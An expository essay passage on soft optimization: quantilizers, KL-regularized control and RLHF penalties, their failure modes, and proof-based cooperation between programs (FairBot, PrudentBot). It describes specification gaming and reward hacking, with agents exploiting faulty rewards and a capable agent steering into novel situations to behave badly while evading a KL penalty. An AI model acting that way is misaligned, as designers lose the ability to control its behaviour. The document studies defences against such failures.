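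Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, supposes that the designers know only that the base's expected hidden cost is at most k. If a policy makes some action t times as likely as the base does, its expected hidden cost could be as high as kt, because all the cost might fall on that action. The policy therefore guarantees an expected utility of E[U] − kt. For any given t, quantilizing with q = 1/t maximizes E[U]. In the post *when to use quantilization*, Carey credits Kosoy with observing that varying t traces out the whole frontier between utility and guaranteed safety.

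The right q depends on k. With the five plans above and k = 0.5, a 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 8.7 − 0.5/0.2 = 6.2, compared with 4.4 for q = 0.1 and 2.74 for pure imitation. If k is 1, q = 0.5 is better than all three and guarantees 4.48.

### Where the guarantee runs out

MIRI reported that Taylor had found two weaknesses in quantilizers, one of which is that they do badly in repeated games. If an agent makes two decisions and quantilizes each with q = 1/8, some pairs of actions become 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. The agent could instead rank whole pairs and sample from the top eighth, so that no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely, but then it has to plan all its decisions together.

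Small deviations from the base policy can compound into a large one over many actions. Suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base policy gives each option a probability of ½. A computer records the trades as 0s and 1s and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. The AI can at most double the base probability of any single trade, but by choosing every trade it could still write any program of that length.

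The other weakness appears when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. Suppose their hidden effects average 100 units of harm and 100 of benefit, so that the base distribution does no net harm. A 0.1-quantilizer might multiply the harm by 10 and lose all of the benefit. Carey showed that if the part of the goal that designers left out can be good or bad without limit, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If that part can be good without limit but its harm is limited, the strategy with the best guarantee is either imitating or maximizing, never anything in between.

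Even when the guarantee holds, the quantilizer may not be very useful. If a human would solve a task by luck only once in a billion tries, the quantilizer needs a q of around one in a billion, and the bound on its hidden cost is then a billion times the hidden cost of the base distribution. Taylor's title describes quantilizers as an alternative to maximizers only "for limited optimization".

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer tasks in which the agent's reward differs from what the designer wants. In one, the agent should drive a car out of a valley but is rewarded for how far right it is, so a maximizer parks on the right-hand hill. In another, a simulated robot should hop forward but is rewarded for how far it leans, so a maximizer leans over and falls. The third is a pinball game in which a maximizer traps the ball between two bumpers and collects points indefinitely. The quantilizers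 learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

Quantilizers outperformed the maximizer in all three tasks, but they clearly outperformed an agent that imitated all the demonstrations only in the hopping robot task, with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Pinball was the only task in which Taylor's guarantee applied, so in theory it should have had the best results. One possible reason it didn't is a shortage of data, since with q = 0.1 the agent had only 38 of the 380 recorded pinball games to learn from. These experiments are better evidence for staying close to what people do than for ranking and cutting off at a quantile.

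### Charging for distance

Control theorists let an agent move away from the base distribution as far as it likes, but make it pay for the distance. They measure distance by the KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. For a policy π and a base γ it is

KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/γ(a))

The ratio π(a)/γ(a) is how many times more likely action a is under the policy π than under the distribution γ. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over actions drawn from π. It is measured in nats and is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

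A KL-regularized agent chooses the policy that maximizes

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖γ)

where β is the price of a nat. The solution is

π*(a) = γ(a)·exp(U(a)/β)/Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute the formula for π* into the objective, which then equals β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*) for every policy π. Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π is π*.

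So the agent multiplies the base probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with utility. For the five stock market plans with β = 10, it chooses the exploit with probability 9.2%, compared with the quantilizer's 1%, even though its KL divergence from the base is smaller (0.39 nats, compared with 1.75).

Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*, trace this objective to Emanuel Todorov (2007) and to Bert Kappen and colleagues (2012), among others. Todorov wanted control problems that are easy to solve. In his version, the agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state and pays for the KL divergence from how the system would behave if left alone. Write r(s) for the reward in state s, V(s) for the value of being there, and z(s) for exp(V(s)/β). Then

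z(s) = exp(r(s)/β) × Σ γ(s′|s)·z(s′)

Unlike the usual equation for optimal control, this one is linear because it contains no maximum over actions, so it can be solved with ordinary linear algebra. Kappen had found a similar simplification for continuous systems with random noise.

Others arrived at the same penalty for other reasons. In relative entropy policy search (2010), Jan Peters and colleagues used relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, to limit how far each update of a robot's policy could move from the data it had already gathered. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) treated the divergence as a measure of the information processing a decision requires, so that an agent with little capacity for it stays near its default behavior. In *Leverage the Average* (2020), Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues proved that a KL penalty makes a learning agent implicitly average its successive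 estimates of how good actions are, so that errors in the estimates tend to cancel.

Taylor's purpose differs from all of these, and not all of these methods protect against hidden costs. Taylor's agent measures distance from a fixed base, whereas Peters and colleagues measure it from recent behavior, and the result of Vieillard and colleagues is about distance from the agent's own previous policy. If each update can make an action up to 10 times as likely, six updates can turn a one-in-a-million action into a certainty.

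### Capping the ratio or capping its average

When its cutoff falls between two actions, a 0.1-quantilizer makes each action in the top tenth exactly 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, so its KL divergence from that distribution is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. More generally, any policy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely has a KL divergence of at most ln(1/q). The converse is false, because KL divergence averages the logarithms of these ratios, and that average can stay low even when a few of the ratios are enormous.

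Suppose that an action has a base probability of one in a million and a hidden cost of one million, and that all other actions have no hidden cost. The base's expected cost is 1, and a 0.1-quantilizer's is at most 10. Now allow another policy the same KL divergence, 2.30 nats. It can put a probability x on the costly action and leave the other actions in their old proportions, which gives a divergence of

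x·ln(x/0.000001) + (1 − x)·ln(1 − x)

apart from a negligible correction. This reaches 2.30 when x is about 0.203. The expected cost is then about 203,000.

A KL-regularized agent will choose this policy if the alternatives all look equally good and the costly action looks better than them by 12.45β. Making the action rarer helps little under a KL limit. If its base probability is one in a billion, the quantilizer's cap falls a thousandfold, but a limit of 2.30 nats still allows the KL-regularized agent to choose the action 13% of the time.

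Between the two limits is the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the policy's average ratio minus 1, with no logarithm. Zhu, Chen and colleagues, in *General Munchausen Reinforcement Learning with Tsallis Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, study a family of divergences that starts with KL and has chi-squared as its second member, with later members punishing large ratios ever more strongly. For the one-in-a-million action, the three limits compare as follows:

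| Limit on the policy | Highest probability of the costly action | Highest expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest ratio at most 10 (quantilizer) | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Average ratio at most 10 (chi-squared) | 0.003 | about 3,000 |
| Average log ratio at most ln 10 (KL) | 0.203 | about 203,000 |

The penalties also differ in how the ratio of the policy's probability to the base distribution's changes as utility rises. A quantilizer's ratio jumps once, from 0 to 1/q. Under a chi-squared penalty, the ratio is 0 up to a threshold and then rises linearly. Under a KL penalty, it is always positive and rises exponentially.

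If every action either succeeds or fails, and successes make up less than q of the base distribution, then some value of β gives a KL-regularized agent exactly the quantilizer's policy. Otherwise, the two are similar only in general ways. Both range from imitating the base distribution to maximizing utility, and neither takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution.

It would be wrong to conclude that only the quantilizer has a guarantee. A commenter on the LessWrong post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* pointed out that KL-penalized learning is the best response to its own worst-case problem, so the real question is which problem designers face. For any hidden cost c,

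E_π[c] ≤ β·KL(π‖γ) + β·ln E_γ[exp(c/β)]

If the designers know a bound on the last term, the KL-regularized policy gives them the highest guaranteed utility. But this is a much stronger assumption than a bound on the average cost under the base. An action with a cost of a million and a probability of one in a million adds only 1 to the average cost, but with β = 1 it makes the average of exp(c) larger than e^999,986. Designers should therefore prefer the quantilizer's assumption unless they know that hidden costs are never extreme, in which case they lose little by using KL.

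### The same distribution in finance

A bank that wants to know how much it might lose can calculate its *expected shortfall*, also known as conditional value at risk. At the 10% level, this is the average loss in the worst tenth of cases. The same number has another formula, which researchers in finance knew by the early 2000s:

ES_q(L) = the largest value of E_P[L] over all distributions P with P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every a

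Here γ is the bank's distribution over outcomes and L is the loss. The bank in effect assumes that an adversary can reweight the outcomes, but can't make any of them more than 1/q times as likely. With q = 0.1, the adversary maximizes the expected loss by putting all the probability on the worst tenth of cases, keeping their relative probabilities the same.

If we replace loss with utility, this worst-case distribution becomes the quantilizer. Taylor's optimality proof is the standard argument for the formula, with good outcomes in place of bad ones. In the stock market example, the 0.1-quantilizer's expected profit of 9.4 is the average profit in the best tenth of the base distribution.

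Philippe Artzner and colleagues showed in 1999 that any risk measure with a few reasonable properties equals the worst expected loss over some set of distributions, much like the economists' maxmin rule. For expected shortfall, that set is all distributions under the cap. In 2012 Amir Ahmadi-Javid proposed the corresponding measure with a limit of ln(1/q) on the KL divergence instead, and called it *entropic value at risk*. For the hidden cost of one million, the expected shortfall at the 10% level is 10 and the entropic value at risk is about 203,000. So the comparison between the two limits was also in print three years before Taylor's paper.

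The finance literature also contains a sharper form of Taylor's guarantee. A quantilizer is one of the distributions under the cap, so its expected hidden cost can't exceed the expected shortfall of that cost, which is often far below 1/q times the average. For example, if q is 0.1 and every action has a hidden cost of 1, the expected shortfall is 1 and Taylor's bound is 10. Using the sharper bound requires knowing more about the cost, though, and Taylor assumed that designers know very little.

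This match is closer than the one between functional decision theory and Gauthier's constrained maximization, because the distribution, the constraint and the proof are all the same. But the use is new. A risk manager reweights outcomes only to measure a danger she can't control. Taylor's agent draws its actions at random from the reweighted distribution, and nothing in the theory of expected shortfall suggests doing that.

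MIRI's announcement mentions neither finance nor control theory. It presents quantilization as a formal version of *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for choosing something good enough. A familiar objection is that an agent could satisfice very effectively by building a maximizer. A quantilizer can avoid this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. Four years later, Carey's discussion of related work also cites nothing on KL control or tail risk. It describes published methods for combining imitation with optimization as variations on a weighted sum of the two rewards, and warns that they can lead to unlimited losses. That warning applies to methods that pick a single action from a continuum, but a KL penalty rules out such policies because it is infinite for them.

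### Sampling from the top

The *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, searches for good solutions by repeating a step much like quantilization. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* describes an algorithm that draws a sample of solutions, scores them, shifts its distribution toward a top percentage of them, and repeats from the new distribution. Each round raises the cap on how much likelier a solution can become than it was under the starting distribution, so six rounds with q = 0.1 can make a solution up to a million times as likely. Unlike a quantilizer, which is meant to stop early, the method is meant to end up concentrated on the best solutions it can find.

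The same paper shows that when scores are noisy, the method favors solutions with a high upper quantile over those with a high average. Suppose half of the samples are a solution that always scores 5, and the other half are a solution that scores 10 20% of the time and 0 otherwise. The top tenth of samples all come from the second solution, although its average is 2. The paper offers a variant that optimizes the average. Taylor's quantilizer avoids the problem by ranking actions by their *expected* utility, but a quantilizer that ranked actions by single noisy trials would have the same problem.

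Carey reports that Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch independently arrived at quantilization in 2017, after Taylor, while working on planning with a learned model of the world. In their case, the utility that might be wrong was the model's estimate of how well a plan would work. They didn't analyze in much detail why the approach succeeds. Their reinvention is some evidence that the idea is natural, because they wanted to protect against errors in a model, not against a missing part of the goal.

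A still simpler method, *best-of-n sampling*, draws n actions from the base and takes the one with the highest utility. People often use it with language models, drawing several answers and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so the probability of choosing it is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same cap as a 0.1-quantilizer, and in the one-in-a-million example its expected cost is also at most 10.

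Best-of-n gets less utility than a quantilizer with the same cap, as Taylor's theorem implies. If utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-10 averages 0.91 and the 0.1-quantilizer 0.95, because 35% of the time none of the ten draws is in the top tenth. But best-of-n needs no estimate of where the top tenth begins. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.40 nats for n = 10. A KL-regularized policy limited to 1.40 nats could still choose the harmful action far more often than best-of-10 does.

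### How the penalty reached language models

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's *Lecture 10* summarizes this last step as maximizing the reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this step. The penalty is a KL divergence, so this is the control theorists' objective with the reference model as γ.

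Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied KL-regularized control to the fine-tuning of sequence models in 2017, in a paper with "KL-control" in its title. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used it in 2019 to train language models on human preferences, and it remained in the work that led to ChatGPT. Machine learning researchers who describe this history credit Todorov and Kappen. Quantilizers may have had some influence through conversation, since the alignment theorist Paul Christiano was one of Ziegler's coauthors, but the formula and the citations come from control theory.

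The reasons developers give are also mostly practical. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that without control, models can, for example, repeat text, switch languages, or write plausible mathematics with very wrong answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, say that KL regularization is meant to stabilize training and prevent overfitting. However, a model that has learned to write gibberish because the reward model scores it highly is a small case of Taylor's problem, so developers needed a solution before any superintelligent agents existed.

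The penalty also has a drawback that gets little attention in either tradition. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the penalty biases the trained model, because the reference model's preferences persist. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, but the reference model produces A only 10% of the time. In the usual reward model, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), so training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 to the power 1/β. The trained model then produces A 14% of the time with β = 1 and 86% of the time with β = 0.1. As β shrinks further, the probability of B approaches zero, although 40% of people prefer it.

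### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward model is wrong, the effect of a KL penalty depends on how common very large errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimize for it.

Suppose the reward model overrates a response by more than t points with probability 1/t². If a policy gives 1% of its probability to responses overrated by more than 10,000 points, its average reward rises by at least 100, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.13 nats. If it gives only 0.1% to responses overrated by more than a million points, its average reward rises by at least 1,000, and the divergence falls to 0.02 nats. Continuing this pattern gives policies with arbitrarily high average reward that are arbitrarily close to the reference model. These policies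 are no more useful than the reference model, because nearly all of their responses are the same as before and the rest get high scores by mistake.

Errors like these are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, each further point of reward from the tail requires more nats of KL divergence than the last, so a KL-regularized agent gains little by exploiting them. Kwa and colleagues proved that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. They also measured existing reward models and found the results consistent with light tails. That was reassuring about the models of 2024, but they warned that many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed and that future rewards might be too.

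A cap on the ratio limits the average error even with heavy tails. In the example, the average error under the reference model is 2 points. A 0.1-quantilizer that selected only for error would raise it to 6.3, the most the cap allows.

Another problem affects both methods. Michael Cohen and colleagues (2024) argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the base is usually a model that predicts a trusted person, not the person. In a situation unlike anything in its data, a good Bayesian predictor should give some probability to many simple hypotheses about what the person would do next, and so to simple actions that the person would never take. A capable agent could bring about such a situation and then behave badly while adding little KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for idealized predictors. They thought the language models of the time were too weak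 to show the exact failure, but found signs of it when they fine-tuned one.

A quantilizer with the same base would have the same weakness. Suppose the imitator gives a terrible action a probability of one in a thousand, when the trusted person's is one in a trillion. A quantilizer that can raise probabilities by at most a factor of 10 could still take that action with a probability of one in a hundred. Cohen and colleagues proposed, as a theoretical alternative, that the agent should avoid anything the trusted person *might* not do.

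Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They assumed that the reward is correlated with what the designers want as long as the agent behaves like the base, and asked how far this correlation can be trusted when the agent behaves differently. Under a chi-squared limit, the average of any quantity can differ from its average under the base by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base. For the one-in-a-million action, the standard deviation of the cost is about 1,000 and the limit in the table above is χ² = 9, so the average cost can rise by at most about 3,000. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared which situations the two policies get into, not just their choices in each situation. Their method controlled the exploitation of faulty rewards better than the usual KL penalty in four test settings, including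 RLHF.

Chi-squared regularization requires errors with a finite standard deviation, which the heavy-tailed errors in the example above don't have. Designers therefore need to know less about the errors than with KL regularization, but more than with a quantilizer.

These results have not displaced KL penalties. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL distance to a reference model. Lambert notes that practice differs when the reward comes from checking an answer, as in mathematics and programming, instead of from a model of human preferences. DAPO, a widely used recipe for such training that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, dropped the KL penalty so that the model could move far from its starting point. This does little harm if the check is perfect, but if the model finds a flaw in the check,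 no penalty keeps it near the reference model.

When developers do keep the penalty, it may not work as the theory assumes. Liu and colleagues found that developers of popular training methods such as GRPO may choose a formula for the KL term because it estimates the size of the divergence well. But training depends on the direction in which the formula pushes the model, and a formula that estimates the size well can still push the model in the wrong direction.

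## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

MIRI's announcement of quantilizers mentioned none of the older mathematics that they match. By contrast, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) has the subtitle "Program Equilibrium via Provability Logic", which uses a term the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had introduced ten years before. The paper, which has Yudkowsky among its six authors, also states in its introduction which of the programs it discusses had already been published. But the idea behind its main result came from Vladimir Slepnev, who posted it on LessWrong in 2010, about two years before he learned of Tennenholtz's paper.

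### Cooperating only with a copy

Suppose that Ann and Beth each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for her. Each program reads the text of the other and then cooperates or defects. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. These programs are completely transparent, unlike Gauthier's translucent people, who recognize each other only some of the time.

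R. Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) each proposed a game between programs that read each other's code. Tennenholtz proposed it again in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). All four found the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

If Ann and Beth both submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets $1,000,000. If Beth submits anything else, Ann's program defects, and Beth gets at most $1,000. In the ordinary dilemma, Beth gains $1,000 by defecting because Ann's move stays the same, but here Beth can't change her program without also changing Ann's move. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect, since neither can gain by switching.

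To recognize a copy of itself, a program needs access to its own text. It can't contain a full quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to be as long as the whole program. Instead, it can store a template with a blank and work out its own text by filling the blank with a quotation of the template. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text this way a *quine*. Tennenholtz avoided the problem by using a programming language with names for the players' programs.

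Tennenholtz also proved a general theorem for games with any number of players. Each player can secure some minimum payoff even if all the others try to hold her below it. If some combination of strategies gives everyone at least this minimum, a program equilibrium exists in which the programs play that combination. Each program checks that all the others match, and if one player has submitted something different, the rest punish her. Game theorists had long known similar "folk theorems" for repeated games, where players can punish in later rounds, but Tennenholtz's version needs only one round.

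Copy-matching is fragile because it depends on exact text. In episode 49 of Filan's podcast (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that an extra space is enough to break it. Writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if the programs match, cooperate, otherwise defect" also breaks it. Ann and Beth can agree on a text beforehand, but two people who write their programs separately will almost certainly defect. Looser checks of the text can be exploited. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and he thought the winner had contained those words and defected anyway.

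Academics were slow to connect these papers too. Tennenholtz mentions forerunners only in a remark about "conditional moves, as discussed by e.g. Howard and Danielson", and he doesn't say that anyone had published his program before. In the conference version of *Program Equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credited the concept to Tennenholtz, but in the journal version (2013) they wrote that Howard had introduced it and Tennenholtz had formalized it. The economist Nakayama had meanwhile extended Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing" one that also cooperates with similar programs. Barasz and colleagues don't cite that work, though it addresses the weakness they set out to fix.

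### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent was written. Running the opponent and copying its move doesn't work when two such programs meet, because each has to run the other running it, and neither ever finishes.

Their program *FairBot* instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Gödel's technique of coding texts as numbers lets this system express facts about programs and proofs. If everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

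It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Both cooperating would be consistent with their rule, and so would both defecting. The answer follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself. The system can therefore prove that sentence only when it can already prove S, which is surprising because one might expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove it for every S.

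The argument for the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as a quine does. L is the sentence "if L has a proof, then S is true".

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check this proof, so it can also prove that L has one. From L and that fact it can prove S. So if L has a proof, S has one too.
2. By assumption, the system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true". Combining this with step 1 gives "if L has a proof, then S is true".
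3. But that is L, so the system has now proved L. It can check that it has done so, and S follows.

Now take two FairBots written by different people. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. Peano arithmetic can prove "if A has a proof, then B is true", because the second FairBot's code tells it to cooperate if it finds such a proof. It can prove "if B has a proof, then A is true" in the same way.
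2. So it can prove that if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of the combined statement "A and B" gives a proof of each half. So Peano arithmetic can prove "if 'A and B' has a proof, then A and B are true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different formal systems.

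Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because each needs a proof to cooperate and defects if it finds none. If each program instead defected when it could prove that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, the same argument would show that both defect.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting against it would pay $1,000 more. LaVictoire (2013), announcing the work on LessWrong, argued against this kind of cooperation because anything in nature that doesn't predict your actions can count as an unconditional cooperator. He wrote that an agent shouldn't make concessions to rocks just because they happened not to fall on it.

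*PrudentBot* adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so *PrudentBot* defects against it.

| Opponent | Copy-matching program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
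| Same design, written differently | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger formal system for the second test. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it can't find a proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires knowing that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent). PrudentBot therefore uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent for this test. FairBot then passes, and the two cooperate by another argument from Löb's theorem.

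Barasz and colleagues proved that to cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator, a program of this general type must consider how its opponent treats a third program. A program that considers only how its opponent treats it can't distinguish the two once it can prove that FairBot will cooperate.

PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent, because one can always write an opponent that rewards or punishes programs for an arbitrary feature, such as cooperating with unconditional defectors. The approach also doesn't extend easily beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In games with several ways to cooperate, similar programs still have to settle on one, as do two agents following functional decision theory.

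### The forum and the literature search

The 2009 LessWrong post *Reformalizing PD* described a hypothetical tournament between programs that can read each other's source code. It proposed that a program should begin with a fixed block of text and cooperate with any opponent that begins with the same block, even if the rest of the code differs. This is more flexible than matching the whole text, but a commenter noted that it would still reject an equivalent program with an extra code comment inside the block.

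Slepnev moved from text to proofs in 2010, in *AI cooperation in practice*. His program looked for a proof that it would make the same move as its opponent, and cooperated if it found one. This formalized Yudkowsky's suggestion to cooperate with those who cooperate only if you do. Slepnev warned that his argument might be wrong, since he had been studying the logic for only four days, but readers checked it and it held up. The program wasn't practical. Slepnev guessed that the necessary proof would be about 10,000 symbols long, and a commenter estimated that a home computer could search all proofs of up to about 50 symbols, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500.

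On May 31, 2012, Slepnev posted part of a draft for an academic paper, *Loebian cooperation version 2*. Its first theorem is Tennenholtz's result about copy-matching programs, but the draft doesn't mention Tennenholtz. In the comments, a reader raised the more general folk theorem. Slepnev replied that he had a similar result, though another user had shown that it failed for more than two players. Tennenholtz had proved his folk theorem for any number of players eight years earlier.

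Slepnev learned this in mid-2012 and announced it in a post titled *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”*. He had looked for earlier work, but with the wrong keywords. LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician, had searched at his request and also found nothing. Slepnev came across a paper by Lance Fortnow while looking for research on decisions with limited computing time. Fortnow had extended Tennenholtz's game to programs that might never halt, by reducing a player's payoff the longer her program ran. Slepnev wrote that the episode gave him a "mini-crisis of faith". He then searched for earlier versions of the proof-based results and found none.

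LaVictoire and his coauthors developed the 2014 paper at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, so they knew the literature by then. They trace copy-matching to McAfee and Howard, further back than Tennenholtz did, and credit Slepnev with the proof about two FairBots. PrudentBot was new. LaVictoire had posted a less successful attempt at such a program in 2012, and the group found PrudentBot only after two of them wrote software to work out what these programs do against each other.

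### Contracts that refer to each other

Economists were working on the same problem, using contracts instead of programs. Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, studied games in which players sign contracts that depend on the other players' contracts. An earlier version, Peters and Szentes (2009), illustrates this with tax treaties. Pennsylvania exempts some out-of-state residents from its income tax if their home state has a reciprocal agreement. A reciprocal agreement is one that exempts the residents of states with reciprocal agreements, so the definition is circular.

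Contracts that depend only on the other side's actions can be ambiguous. Suppose two firms each promise to charge a high price if the other does, and to sell at cost otherwise. Both charging the high price is consistent with these contracts, and so is both selling at cost. This is the same puzzle as the meeting of two FairBots, but Peters and Szentes solve it differently. They number every possible text, using Gödel's coding, and let each contract depend on the *number* of the other. The contract they want comes from a template:

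"Cooperate if the other contract's number is that of the text you get by putting x into template number x. Otherwise, defect."

If x is this template's own number, the template describes the finished contract, so the contract cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This is the same idea as the copy-matching program, and the template works as it does in a quine. Barasz and colleagues also use Gödel's coding to let FairBot refer to itself, but they use it for statements about proofs too, which Peters and Szentes don't need.

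Peters and Szentes's main contribution was to extend the idea to players with private information. A player's choice of contract can then reveal what she knows, which prevents the players from reaching some outcomes that a central planner could arrange. Barasz and colleagues have no comparable result, because their programs have no private information.

The 2009 version also notes that matching text is fragile. It says that no Turing machine can avoid the problem, but that a more general contract can, by checking whether the other contract describes the same *function*, regardless of wording. This can't be right in general. For any statement in arithmetic, we can write a contract that behaves like the target contract if the statement is true and differently if it is false. A formula that could recognize every equivalent contract would therefore also identify the true statements in arithmetic,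 and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in arithmetic can do that. FairBot avoids this difficulty because it only has to find a proof that this opponent will cooperate, not recognize every equivalent program.

The 2009 version cites Tennenholtz. It predates Slepnev's first post about proofs by more than a year, so the economists can't have taken anything from FairBot. Slepnev listed the economists' paper among his discoveries in 2012, two years after his own proof, and Barasz and colleagues cite it. The two groups therefore worked independently on how agreements can refer to each other, but only the economists started from Tennenholtz.

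### Shorter proofs and random stopping

Barasz and colleagues let their programs search through proofs of any length, and said that suitable versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length were well known among logicians. Slepnev's draft had stated one such version. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a more careful one, which shows that two FairBots with limited searches will cooperate if the limits are high enough. He presented this as an improvement on Tennenholtz's and Fortnow's equilibria, which depend on matching text. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell argued that such games deserve study even when the players aren't in equilibrium, because designers who can't foresee what their programs will do against each other can't choose the best one.

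*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that achieves cooperation without proofs. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain has probability ε of stopping at each step. With ε = 0.01, it lasts 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so both players' programs always cooperate.

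Suppose Ann submits this program with ε = 0.01, and Beth considers one that defects with probability *q*. Defecting gains Beth $1,000 × *q* on average. But 99% of the time Ann's program copies what Beth's does in the simulation, which costs Beth $990,000 × *q*, so her best choice is to cooperate every time. However, Ann's program cooperates 1% of the time even with a program that always defects.

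Oesterheld later proved that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other, although they use quite different methods. PrudentBot needs a small change before it and Oesterheld's program can cooperate, because PrudentBot's second test rejects a program that sometimes cooperates with unconditional defectors. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, extends the simulation approach to games with more players. It recovers a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's, but only if the programs share a source of random numbers.

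Researchers still have no agreed definition of the robustness that all this work aims at. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who saw the later paper found this strange. One possible definition would require a program to treat all opponents that behave alike in the same way. Filan pointed out that this wouldn't apply to two copy-matching programs with different wording, which don't behave alike because each cooperates only with its own copies. Slepnev ran into much the same difficulty while writing his 2012 draft.

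Language models have made such games easier to play in practice because they can both write and read programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs over repeated games, in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the programs were cooperative, some only maximized their own payoff, and some were deceptive. A model that reads an opponent's code can recognize a cooperative program even when it is written in an unfamiliar way, but unlike FairBot, it has no guarantee of being right. Researchers still use the theory alongside such experiments. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), for example, derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem.

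### Whether the citations helped

Slepnev had the central result two years before he knew of Tennenholtz's work, so citing that work can't have sped up the result. If he had found Tennenholtz's work earlier, he wouldn't have had to prove the copy-matching theorem again, and he would have had a folk theorem that holds for more than two players. The mathematics in Critch's theorem also comes from logic and the forum posts, not from the earlier game theory.

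The citations probably did more for the work that combined the two literatures. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) starts from economists' models of contracts that depend on each other, and extends Oesterheld's programs to implement its equilibria when players have private information. That would have been harder if alignment theorists had kept calling the subject "quining cooperation", a name no economist would have searched for. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* similarly combines separately known proofs for several ways of making cooperation rational into one theorem, with language-model agents in mind.

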